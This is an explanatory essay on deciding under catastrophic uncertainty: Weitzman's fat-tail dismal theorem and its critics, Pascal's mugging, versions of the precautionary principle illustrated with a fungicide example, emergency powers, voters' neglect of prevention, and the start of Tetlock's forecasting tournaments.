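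The price is now the average of exp(2s²) over all these values of s. The average is infinite because the probability density of s falls only as a power of s, while exp(2s²) grows faster than any power. More observations make large values of s less likely, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of them.

The forecast of consumption gets a fat tail in the same way, because averaging normal curves with different spreads gives a Student's t distribution. With ten observations and a standard choice of prior, the tail exponent is 10. That would be harmless in a flood record, but here it describes the logarithm of consumption. Far enough into the tail, doubling the logarithm divides the probability by about a thousand. Going from a hundredth of today's consumption to a ten-thousandth is one such doubling, and it multiplies the value of an extra unit by 10,000. The next doubling, to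 a hundred-millionth, multiplies that value by 100 million, while the probability again falls only by a factor of about a thousand.

### How the answer depends on the cut-off

An analyst can easily avoid infinite prices by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. In the example below, consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level or lower, and otherwise stays the same. It falls only in whole factors of ten. Under the fat tail, the chance of losing at least x factors of ten is 1% divided by x³, which is 0.125% for a fall to a hundredth or lower and 0.037% for a fall to a thousandth or lower. Under the thin tail, each further factor of ten is a thousandth as likely. η is 2, and the analyst treats any outcome below the minimum as if it were at the minimum.

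| Minimum consumption, compared with today | Price with thin tail | Price with fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1/100 | 2.09 | 14.4 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.10 | 381 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.10 | 15,850 |

With the thin tail, an analyst can ignore outcomes below a hundredth of today's consumption and the price barely changes. With the fat tail, each lower minimum gives a very different price. In the last row, 99% of the price comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 6,400. A simulation of 1,000 random futures would have an 86% chance of including none of these outcomes. Weitzman criticised integrated assessment models because the few that simulated uncertainty usually cut off the tail or sampled too little of it.

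He based the minimum on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people accept in exchange for small risks of death. Studies put it at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person, which implies a minimum of 1% of today's consumption. The end of civilisation would presumably be worse than one death per person, but nobody knows by how much. If society faces a 0.5% chance of civilisation ending, his formulas imply that it should pay up to 33% of its consumption to remove the risk when the multiple is 100, 83% when it is 1,000 and 98% when it is 10,000. These answers are all finite, but they are little help to a government that cannot choose between the multiples.

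### Climate sensitivity since 2009

Weitzman's main evidence for a fat tail was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, and said it could not rule out substantially higher values. Weitzman averaged 22 studies that the IPCC had cited and concluded there was about a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C.

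The upper tail of climate sensitivity is long because of feedbacks. Without them, a doubling of CO₂ would warm the world by about 1.2 °C. But warming melts ice, for example, which exposes a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, the total is 1.2/(1 − f). That gives 3 °C for f = 0.6, 6 °C for 0.8 and 12 °C for 0.9, so when f is high, a small error in it changes the total a lot. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) describes Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker's result that if uncertainty about f follows a normal distribution, climate sensitivity has a power-law tail, with a density exponent of 2 and therefore a tail exponent of 1.

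Weitzman also allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils, which he assumed would raise f by 0.067. This increased his 7 °C to 11.5 °C and his 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude".

Estimates of the upper end of climate sensitivity have fallen since then. In 2021 the IPCC kept its best estimate of 3 °C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, and gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly, the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded has dropped from Weitzman's 7 °C to 5 °C. With his allowance for thawing soils, that level would be 6.9 °C instead of 11.5 °C. Some scientists still argue for higher values, including James Hansen and colleagues, who estimated a sensitivity of about 4.8 °C in 2023.

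This makes Weitzman's numerical illustration much less alarming, but it does not show that the tail is thin, because a few percentiles are not enough to distinguish a power law from a thin-tailed curve with a wide spread. Conte and Kelly (2021) surveyed work on fat tails in environmental economics in *Understanding the Improbable* and knew of no study that had tested which of the two fits the estimates. The IPCC also has less confidence in its upper limit of 5 °C than in its lower limit.

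Physics also limits how fast the world can warm. The higher the sensitivity, the longer the climate takes to reach its final temperature, so even an unlimited sensitivity may produce only limited warming by a given date. But the theorem is about consumption, and nobody has observed how much consumption an economy loses after 7 °C of warming. Modellers usually assume that damage reduces consumption by a factor of 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming. Weitzman preferred exp(−bT²). If both formulas are set to give a loss of 2.5% at 2.5 °C, they give similar losses at 5 °C (9% and 10%) but very different ones at 20 °C (62% and 80%). Millner points out that under the usual formulas people would still be consuming something at temperatures that boil blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some temperature that the world has any chance of reaching, the infinite result returns even with limited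 warming.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only in the special case where fat tails, strong risk aversion and unlimited losses occur together. He also thought it would justify unlimited spending to prevent any remote catastrophe. If η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption, even one in a trillion, makes expected utility infinitely bad. Society would then have to give up nearly everything to remove a tiny risk from asteroids. In fact, it spends very little on asteroid defence, which suggests that people do not have such preferences.

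A fat tail of possible damage is also not enough to determine what a government should do. Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty* quotes Nordhaus's example of an asteroid that nobody can deflect. The tail of the damage has no bearing on policy, however fat it is, because no policy could prevent the impact.

Other economists, including Larry Karp, noticed that Weitzman's infinite price applies only to the first unit of consumption saved for the future. Suppose that future consumption has a 1% chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's, that η is 2, and that society does not discount the future. The first unit saved is infinitely valuable because it might be all that people have. But once they are sure of having something, further units are worth much less, and the best amount to save is 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is 1 in 10,000, the best amount to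 save is 3%.

Millner answers that nobody can send consumption to a ruined world with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. He therefore lets climate policy change the tail of the temperature distribution. Suppose that this tail has exponent α and that consumption falls as warming to the power −γ. For η above 1, the loss of utility then grows as warming to the power γ(η − 1), and its average is finite only if

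α > γ(η − 1).

With α = 1, as in Roe and Baker's result, and γ = 2, as in DICE, this requires η below 1.5. With γ = 6.7, Weitzman's 2010 estimate, it requires η below 1.15. Economists often use η = 2, so the problem can remain despite Karp's objection, provided that the tail is that fat and no policy makes it thinner.

Nordhaus also expected people to learn how sensitive the climate is. If it is extremely sensitive, temperatures should rise unusually fast over the next 50 years, and governments could then cut emissions more sharply. Conte and Kelly describe models in which a few decades of observations remove much of the danger, because slow feedbacks take longer to detect but also leave more time to respond. Weitzman was less optimistic, since carbon dioxide already in the air keeps affecting the climate for centuries. The harm from waiting depends on whether people can detect the worst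 feedbacks before they become irreversible.

### Utility functions that give finite answers

The theorem also depends on the shape of the utility function near zero consumption, where economists have almost no evidence. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility can rank every possible gamble only if utility is bounded, meaning that it has both an upper and a lower limit. Kenneth Arrow later showed that for gambles with a finite average payoff, utility need only have a lower limit and rise with consumption at a decreasing rate. The function in Weitzman's model meets that weaker condition only if η is below 1. Keeping his price finite also requires that the value of an extra unit of consumption not become infinite at zero consumption, but with constant relative risk aversion it always does.

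A small change to the function solves this. If an extra unit is worth an amount proportional to (C + 0.1)^(−2) instead of C^(−2), the price in the fat-tailed example levels off at about 1.4 as the minimum is lowered. With an added constant of 0.01, it levels off at about 7. Millner recommends a function of this kind and finds that the answer hardly depends on the constant once it is above about 1 in his version. Some studies of people's choices put the constant well above 1, but others find negative values, which would not remove the problem.

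Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, put two utility functions that satisfy the conditions into a simplified version of DICE with fat-tailed uncertainty. They found that small changes in the assumptions had little effect on the best policy. Greater uncertainty led to less spending on emission cuts and more investment in the rest of the economy, because richer people can better withstand a shock. Their work shows that fat tails and cost-benefit analysis are compatible, but it doesn't establish which utility function is right for losses that nobody has experienced.

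Catastrophes can still matter when utility is bounded. Weitzman's calculation that society should pay 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk uses a bounded utility function. With any bound, changes to sufficiently rare outcomes cannot reverse a clear preference between two policies, but how rare they must be depends on where the bound is set. Millner shows that if a few people are extremely averse to risk, total utility can be unbounded even when each person's utility is bounded.

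### Pindyck and competing catastrophes

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2011 that the case for strong climate policy does not depend on a fat-tailed distribution of outcomes. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. The limit keeps the weight on extreme outcomes from growing indefinitely, so moderately bad outcomes can decide the result, and these may be less likely under a fat-tailed distribution.

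Pindyck also objected to studying climate change alone, because the same money could go to preventing pandemics, nuclear war or other disasters. In a model he and Ian Martin published in 2015, society can permanently give up a share of its consumption to prevent a given catastrophe. The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, because each payment leaves society poorer and makes the next one a greater sacrifice.

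Suppose there are five independent catastrophes. Preventing any one of them alone would be worth 20% of consumption and cost 15%, so each project passes a separate cost-benefit test. With η = 2, Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the number of projects n that maximises (1 + 0.25n)/1.176^n.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.063 |
| 2 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 1.075 |
| 4 | 1.044 |
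| 5 | 0.998 |

Society should prevent two of the five and live with the other three. Preventing all five would take more than half of its consumption and leave it slightly worse off than preventing none. When costs and benefits are small, this interaction disappears and the usual separate tests work well.

Weitzman accepted that his theorem might apply to other dangers, but climate change worried him most. He put the chance of a very large asteroid impact within two centuries thousands of times lower than his 1% estimate for extreme warming. He was much less worried than Taleb about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection and few modified genes would help a wild plant survive. Both men reason from fat tails and the limits of past data, but they set opposite priorities because they judge the biology differently.

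### Which possibilities to include

Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, called the infinite result "absurd", since society would never pay an infinite amount to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. He treated the theorem as a warning that an analysis of a possible catastrophe must examine the tail, and admitted that almost nobody knows how fat the tail is. The change from his 2009 paper was partly one of tone, because he had already written there that the lasting problem was the dependence on arbitrary limits.

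A finite answer can have the same practical effect as an infinite one. Conte and Kelly note that in a 2017 version of DICE, eliminating all carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. Any analysis that justifies paying more than that supports zero emissions, whether the figure is 10% or infinity. In one study they describe, society should pay 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming if minimum consumption is 0.5% of today's level. In another, which assumes much milder damage at high temperatures, the figure is only 3–5%.

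Dethier, a philosopher, argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about facts than about which possibilities belong in a model. Both think the collapse of civilisation is very unlikely, and neither claims to know its probability. Nordhaus takes this as a reason to leave collapse out of the model. He would base policy on current best estimates, revise it as surprises arrive, and let panels of experts consider dangers that a single modeller cannot assess. Weitzman thinks leaving an outcome out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which nobody can justify.

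If Dethier is right, better climate data alone will not settle the dispute. Economists would also have to compare the policies that follow from each approach. If the policies were the same, the simpler models would be good enough. He also asks economists to treat speculative possibilities consistently, because a model that includes speculative climate disasters but leaves out equally speculative wars or technologies will exaggerate the benefits of climate policy.

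Evidence can move a possibility from speculation into ordinary risk analysis, and a thinner temperature tail can satisfy Millner's condition, but evidence cannot settle some of the modelling choices. Millner notes that another standard rule for expressing ignorance gives a prior for s that falls exponentially instead of as a power. The price in the normal example is still infinite under this prior, because exp(2s²) grows faster than the prior falls. To make the price finite, an analyst has to give large values of s much less weight than either rule does, and needs a reason for doing so.

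### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The same difficulty arises wherever people multiply probabilities by values that have no limit. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it would give up a large, certain gain for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently larger one. The corresponding rule for losses would accept a certain disaster to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. Taleb's argument about ruin leads to a similar result when he treats ruin as an infinite harm.

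Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the problem known as Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money than it contains. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But whatever small probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

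Pascal could refuse if his utility is bounded, because there is then a limit to how much any offer can matter to him. But close to the bound, a disaster that kills ten times as many people hardly counts as worse. He could also ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But he would then always ignore a danger with a probability of one in ten million each day, although it adds up to about 0.4% over a century.

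Another reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, raising the offer does not help the mugger. Weitzman's theorem depends on the same comparison, and in his model the probability of a disaster falls too slowly to offset its growing harm. There are good reasons to expect the probability to fall faster for a stranger's promises, since anyone can easily name a bigger number, but nobody has an equally simple argument that it does so for climate disasters.

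Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives also have strange consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of tickets, each with a slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger prize. If each ticket has 99% of the previous one's chance of winning, every exchange looks attractive, but after 1,000 exchanges a certain prize has become a 1 in 23,000 chance. Someone who rejects the final ticket must either refuse one of the exchanges, however much larger the prize, or prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last.

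A person can reject fanaticism and still share much of Weitzman's concern. He put the chance of extreme warming at 1%, which is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging and higher than the chance of fire that many homeowners insure against. If the IPCC's narrower range is right, the chance is now much lower, and the case for paying to avoid the worst warming depends more on outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate.

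## Precaution and public authority in political theory

Unlike someone who gives their own wallet to Pascal's mugger, a government that acts against a possible catastrophe spends other people's money and restricts what they may do. If it does nothing, other people bear the danger. Political theorists therefore ask what rule a state should follow when nobody knows the probabilities, who should have to prove that an activity is safe or dangerous, and who may decide.

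The precautionary principle calls for action before anyone has established how probable a grave harm is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

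### Choosing the least bad worst case

Suppose a fungus threatens the staple crop of a poor country. The government can spray a new fungicide on all its farmland now, or wait two years for safety tests. The fungus may stay mild or destroy the harvest, and the fungicide may turn out to poison drinking water. If the government waits, the tests will reveal any poison before it does harm. The number of deaths would be:

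| | Neither danger is real | Fungus destroys the harvest | Fungicide is toxic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray now | 1,000 | 5,000 | 61,000 | 65,000 |
| Wait for tests | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Spraying could kill 65,000 people and waiting could kill 100,000, so spraying is the maximin choice. Applying the rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, and argued that they would judge its institutions by how the worst-off fared.

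In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) objected that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however safe the plane and however good the job. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely outcome alone decide the choice. He argued that people should instead assign probabilities, even rough personal ones, and maximise expected utility.

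The two rules can lead to different choices about the fungus. Suppose it has a 1% chance of destroying the harvest, and the fungicide independently has a 5% chance of being toxic. Spraying then causes 4,040 deaths on average, compared with 2,980 from waiting. Spraying is still the maximin choice, and would be even if the chance of famine were one in a million.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under conditions he took from Rawls. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-makers must care little about doing better than the outcome maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the dangers must be realistic. Buying insurance often meets these conditions, but the Chicago job does not, because accident rates are available and a better job matters a great deal to most people.

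The choice between spraying and waiting does not meet them either, because spraying could still kill 65,000 people and so guarantees no outcome that a government could accept. But suppose the government could also wait and buy enough foreign grain to limit deaths to 2,000 if the fungus stays mild and 3,000 if it destroys the harvest. Gardiner's principle then favours buying the grain, provided that the government cares little about the difference between 3,000 deaths and the 1,000 it could hope for by spraying. Few governments would want to say that in public, but the alternative is to risk tens of thousands of lives.

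Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones. That is largely true here. If both dangers have the same probability, and it exceeds about 1.6%, buying grain leads to fewer expected deaths than spraying. An official can reach the right answer by following Gardiner's principle without using that figure, but is then probably assuming that the dangers are not much less likely than 1.6%.

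Lara Buchak offers another defence of worst-case reasoning in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), arguing that an aversion to risk supports it better than an aversion to missing probabilities. On her view, people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, so precaution can still be justified after scientists have estimated the probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It points to navigators' varied safety practices, which do not fit on a single scale from weak to strong precaution.

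### When every option is dangerous

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called this form "literally paralyzing", because in the cases that matter every step carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a fungus threatens a crop, for example, the principle forbids spraying, because the fungicide may be toxic, but also forbids waiting, because the harvest may fail. Spraying half the fields is forbidden too, because it carries some of each risk. In practice, people who invoke the strong principle usually reach a decision anyway, but only by overlooking one of the dangers.

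In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower rule, under which governments take precautions against worst cases that could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. Where probabilities are available, Sunstein would use them. If the chance of famine were 1% and the chance of poison 5%, he could therefore accept waiting, and would consider paying extra for grain as insurance.

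*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds a rule for harms that cannot be undone. Sunstein thinks regulators who know little about such a harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for an option. The government could make the fungicide and store it near the fields while the tests continue. It could then spray within days if the fungus began to spread, and would lose only the cost of production if the tests showed that the fungicide was poisonous.

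The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to make the precautionary principle consistent without giving up its generality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he begins with a rule about rules, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Anyone who applies the principle must then specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and keep them in proportion. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that the principle must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends, and efficiency, which means choosing the least costly precaution that meets this condition.

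A rule against any policy that could conceivably kill 50,000 people is inconsistent, because it forbids both spraying and waiting. Steel would set a safety target first and then choose the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose the fungus has already destroyed harvests in neighbouring countries, while the danger from the fungicide is speculative. A rule that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism then forbids waiting and permits spraying. If both dangers have such a mechanism, the rule contradicts itself again, and the government has to demand stronger evidence, accept a less ambitious target or find another option, such as the grain.

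Steel applies this to climate change and argues, according to Frank (2017) in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, that there is no scientifically plausible way for aggressive emission cuts to cause a catastrophe of their own. This claim is easier to accept for a rising carbon tax than for an overnight ban on fossil fuels. His method also has an awkward consequence. Critics of the fungicide must provide stronger evidence when there is stronger evidence that going without it is harmful, so a manufacturer can make their task harder by paying for research into that harm. If the harm is real, officials should know about it, but they will hear much less about harms that no company has a reason to study.

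### How plausible a danger must be

Maximin appears to need no probabilities, but somebody has to decide which outcomes to put in the table. Suppose an official suggests that spraying might breed a resistant fungus that would starve 200,000 people. If the government adds that possibility, maximin switches from spraying to waiting. If another official then imagines an even worse consequence of waiting, it switches back. Every other rule contains a similar filter:

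| Rule | How it filters possible dangers |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Someone chooses which outcomes to list |
| Gardiner's principle | Dangers must be realistic |
| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Probabilities count where they are available, and someone must decide which worst cases to take seriously where they are not |
| Steel's principle | Evidence must reach a chosen standard, such as a plausible mechanism |
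| Expected utility | Every outcome counts in proportion to its probability |

Martin Peterson has examined a rule without a filter, which excludes any option that carries any chance of an outcome worse than a set limit. If the limit is 50,000 deaths, and both spraying and waiting carry some chance of exceeding it, the government may do neither. Taleb's version avoids this problem because it applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system, and it requires near-certainty of safety instead of certainty. Tetlock's objection that precaution gives a veto to anyone who can describe a disaster is strongest against rules with a weak filter.

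The philosopher David Resnik thinks governments should take "reasonable measures" against plausible threats, but he denies that plausibility is a form of probability. He would judge a threat by criteria such as whether it fits established science, whether something similar has happened before and how much it would explain. A threat can pass this test even if people consider it almost impossible. The test works well for rejecting dangers with no scientific basis, but it does not help a government choose between two plausible dangers, because the government then has to judge which is more likely or which is worse.

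Such a comparison can be much less demanding than a forecast. If p is the chance that the fungus destroys the harvest and q the chance that the fungicide is toxic, spraying causes fewer expected deaths than waiting when

q < 0.017 + 1.57p.

An official who thinks famine is at least as likely as poisoning can therefore recommend spraying without estimating the probability of either. Precaution requires rough judgements of likelihood like this one, but not precise probabilities.

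### Who has to prove what

A regulator can err by banning something harmless or by permitting something harmful. Scientists usually guard more carefully against the first kind of error, a false alarm, because false findings mislead later research. Many defenders of precaution think regulators should worry more about the second.

Suppose companies submit 100 new chemicals, of which 10 are harmful. Each undergoes a study that, at the usual scientific standard of evidence, detects 60% of the harmful chemicals and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the regulator bans only the flagged chemicals, it allows the sale of 4 harmful ones and bans 4 or 5 harmless ones. If it lowers the standard of evidence so that the same study detects 95% of the harmful chemicals, the false alarm rate rises to 40%. The regulator then allows the sale of half a harmful chemical on average, but bans 36 harmless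 ones. The stricter policy is worthwhile only if allowing the sale of one harmful chemical is worse than banning nine harmless ones, which may well be the case for a substance like asbestos but not for a slightly irritating shampoo.

Reversing the burden of proof requires companies to meet some standard before they may sell a product, though not to prove that it is absolutely safe. Without the reversal, opponents must meet a standard before the state may ban the product. The change affects how much people find out, because a company that can sell a product until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to study it. Alessandra Arcuri has proposed sharing the burden, so that opponents must first offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company must then supply information about its product.

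Regulators can also act on a cautious assumption until better evidence arrives. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by dividing the dose that appears acceptable in animals by 100. They can use this safety margin without believing that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats, and regulators can change it for a particular substance when they learn more.

### Heeding the worse prognosis or preparing to recover

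Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had made it possible to damage the whole future of humanity, and that when forecasts of such damage conflict, people have a duty to heed the worse one. He reasoned that large interventions have many more ways to go wrong than to go right, and that technologies develop a momentum that makes them hard to stop. Jonas thought people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, because future people cannot consent to the risk.

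Critics object that giving more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety will distort what people believe. Defenders can reply that a regulator may act as if a pessimistic forecast were true without believing it, as toxicologists do with their safety factor. But Jonas's duty is hard to apply when each option has a pessimistic forecast. A government would wait if it heeded the warning about the fungicide, but spray if it heeded the one about the fungus. Jonas's absolute prohibition does not decide this case either, since neither option threatens humanity as a whole.

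The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took nearly the opposite view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it has appeared. He argued that people learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a society that forbids every trial that might fail loses the knowledge and wealth that would have made it safer. He accepted anticipation where officials know what is coming and what to do about it, but thought they seldom do.

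Suppose a country can name 20 possible disasters, each of which would cost €10 billion, and that exactly one will happen. Specific protection costs €1 billion per disaster and works perfectly. Protecting against all 20 costs €20 billion, twice as much as the disaster would. A general reserve of engineers, hospital beds and money costs €3 billion and halves the damage from any of them, for a total cost of €8 billion. If forecasters could shorten the list to five, specific protection would cost €5 billion and would be the better choice, so the case for resilience depends on how poor the forecasts are.

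Wildavsky's argument also depends on the disaster leaving people the means to recover. The reserve is useless against an event that destroys it, and nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. The argument is therefore strong for most industrial accidents but weak for the irreversible harm that concerned Jonas. Buying grain in the fungus example combines the two approaches, because the government acts in advance but does not have to know whether the harvest will fail.

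### What scientific advisers owe the public

A government usually learns about a possible catastrophe from scientists, whose choices affect what it is told. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence is enough. A hidden defect in a drug does more harm than one in a belt buckle, so the drug should face a stricter test. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the value judgments to the people making the decisions.

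Frank thinks advisers have a duty both to describe uncertainty honestly and to consider which errors would do most harm. Probabilities already depend on choices that the evidence does not settle, such as the form of a model, and officials may not understand an account of every choice. He draws on Kevin Elliott's principle of "no passing the buck", under which scientists must use their own judgement when giving officials uninterpreted data would be harmful or infeasible.

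Frank applies this to economists who estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Simon Dietz allowed for fat-tailed losses of up to 99% of consumption. Assuming the world stabilised greenhouse gases at a moderate level, he found average damage of $224 to $378 a tonne, depending on the discount rate and attitude to risk. A US government working group had obtained about $43 from a version of the same model, but it discounted future damage more heavily, so the figures are not fully comparable. Frank argues that if the evidence permits both approaches, economists may have a duty to include the fat tail, because underestimating a catastrophe would do more harm than overestimating it. He admits that this argument is weaker if the fat-tailed model is also scientifically worse, and he rejects the unlimited payments that the dismal theorem would imply.

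An adviser who exaggerates a danger to get a government to act makes a decision that belongs to the government. False reassurance can be just as harmful. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told reporters there was no danger. A week later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter, but an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced his sentence. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and its probability was low even after the tremors. An adviser could honestly have said the danger was small but higher than usual, and left residents to decide whether to sleep outdoors.

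### Emergency powers

Precaution often requires action before the evidence is complete, and a single leader can act faster than a parliament. Jonas suspected that an authoritarian government might be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary sacrifices, though he recognised the dangers. In 1922, the German jurist Carl Schmitt had defined the sovereign as whoever decides that an exception to the normal order exists. If Schmitt was right, whoever may declare an emergency can escape every other limit. In February 1933, for example, the German government used the constitution's emergency article to suspend basic freedoms after a fire in the parliament building, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

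Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions around the world to see whether emergency powers help governments cope with natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of a given severity. Human rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the higher death tolls, and think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The comparison does not support the common belief that concentrating power saves lives, but it also does not prove that emergency powers cause the additional deaths, because countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that raise the death toll.

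Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should become harder to keep the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, but the next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70% and all later ones 80%, so a minority of little more than a fifth could eventually end it. This scheme suits a terrorist attack or an epidemic, which has a recognisable beginning and usually an end, much better than climate change or flood risk, which lasts for generations. Ordinary laws, such as the Dutch dike standards, can deal with these long-term dangers without suspending anyone's rights.

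### Why prevention wins few votes

Elected governments also have a reason to do too little. When prevention works, voters can't easily tell a disaster that the government averted from one that was never going to occur. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward prevention. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in more than 3,000 US counties, for the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for the damage each county had suffered.

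Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If that is roughly right, politicians who based spending on what voters rewarded were wasting a great deal of money.

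The $15 estimate is uncertain because a few very large disasters account for much of the damage. A 2005 study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which examined individual projects instead of county spending, found savings of about $4 per dollar. Preparedness would be a good investment at either figure. The finding about voters is limited because it comes from small programmes. Spread evenly, the $195 million comes to about $60,000 per county a year, which few residents would notice. This is good evidence that small preparedness programmes win no votes, but it cannot show how voters would respond to a large and visible one.

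Later research supports the finding that voters respond to relief. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that US voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but respond much more strongly to what officials do about it. If a president refuses a governor's request for aid, the president loses votes and the governor gains votes. In Germany, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the governing Social Democrats' share of the vote in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points in the national election a few weeks later. About a quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

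These studies barely cover how voters respond to prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) argue that voters who don't reward it are not necessarily short-sighted, since they often cannot tell whether a politician is spending on a real danger or on a wasteful project. If so, independent assessments of the danger could make prevention more rewarding for politicians, provided that voters trust the assessors. The Dutch dike standards help in a similar way, because voters can check before a flood whether the government is meeting them.

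## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute between Tetlock and Taleb

An independent assessment of a danger helps voters and officials only if the assessors judge probabilities better than other people do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career testing whether anyone can. His 2005 book showed that political experts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often the events happened. Taleb praised that research in *The Black Swan*. Tetlock then looked for people who could do better, and he and Taleb have disagreed since about whether such people can help protect against catastrophes.

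### The intelligence tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year contest between teams of researchers to find better ways of forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that over 25,000 forecasters took part in the contest.

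IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones. This ruled out questions that hardly anyone can answer, such as whether share prices will rise tomorrow, and questions that nearly everyone gets right, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow. The question writers chose events they judged 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in Syria in 2013. The answers also had to become known soon, so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

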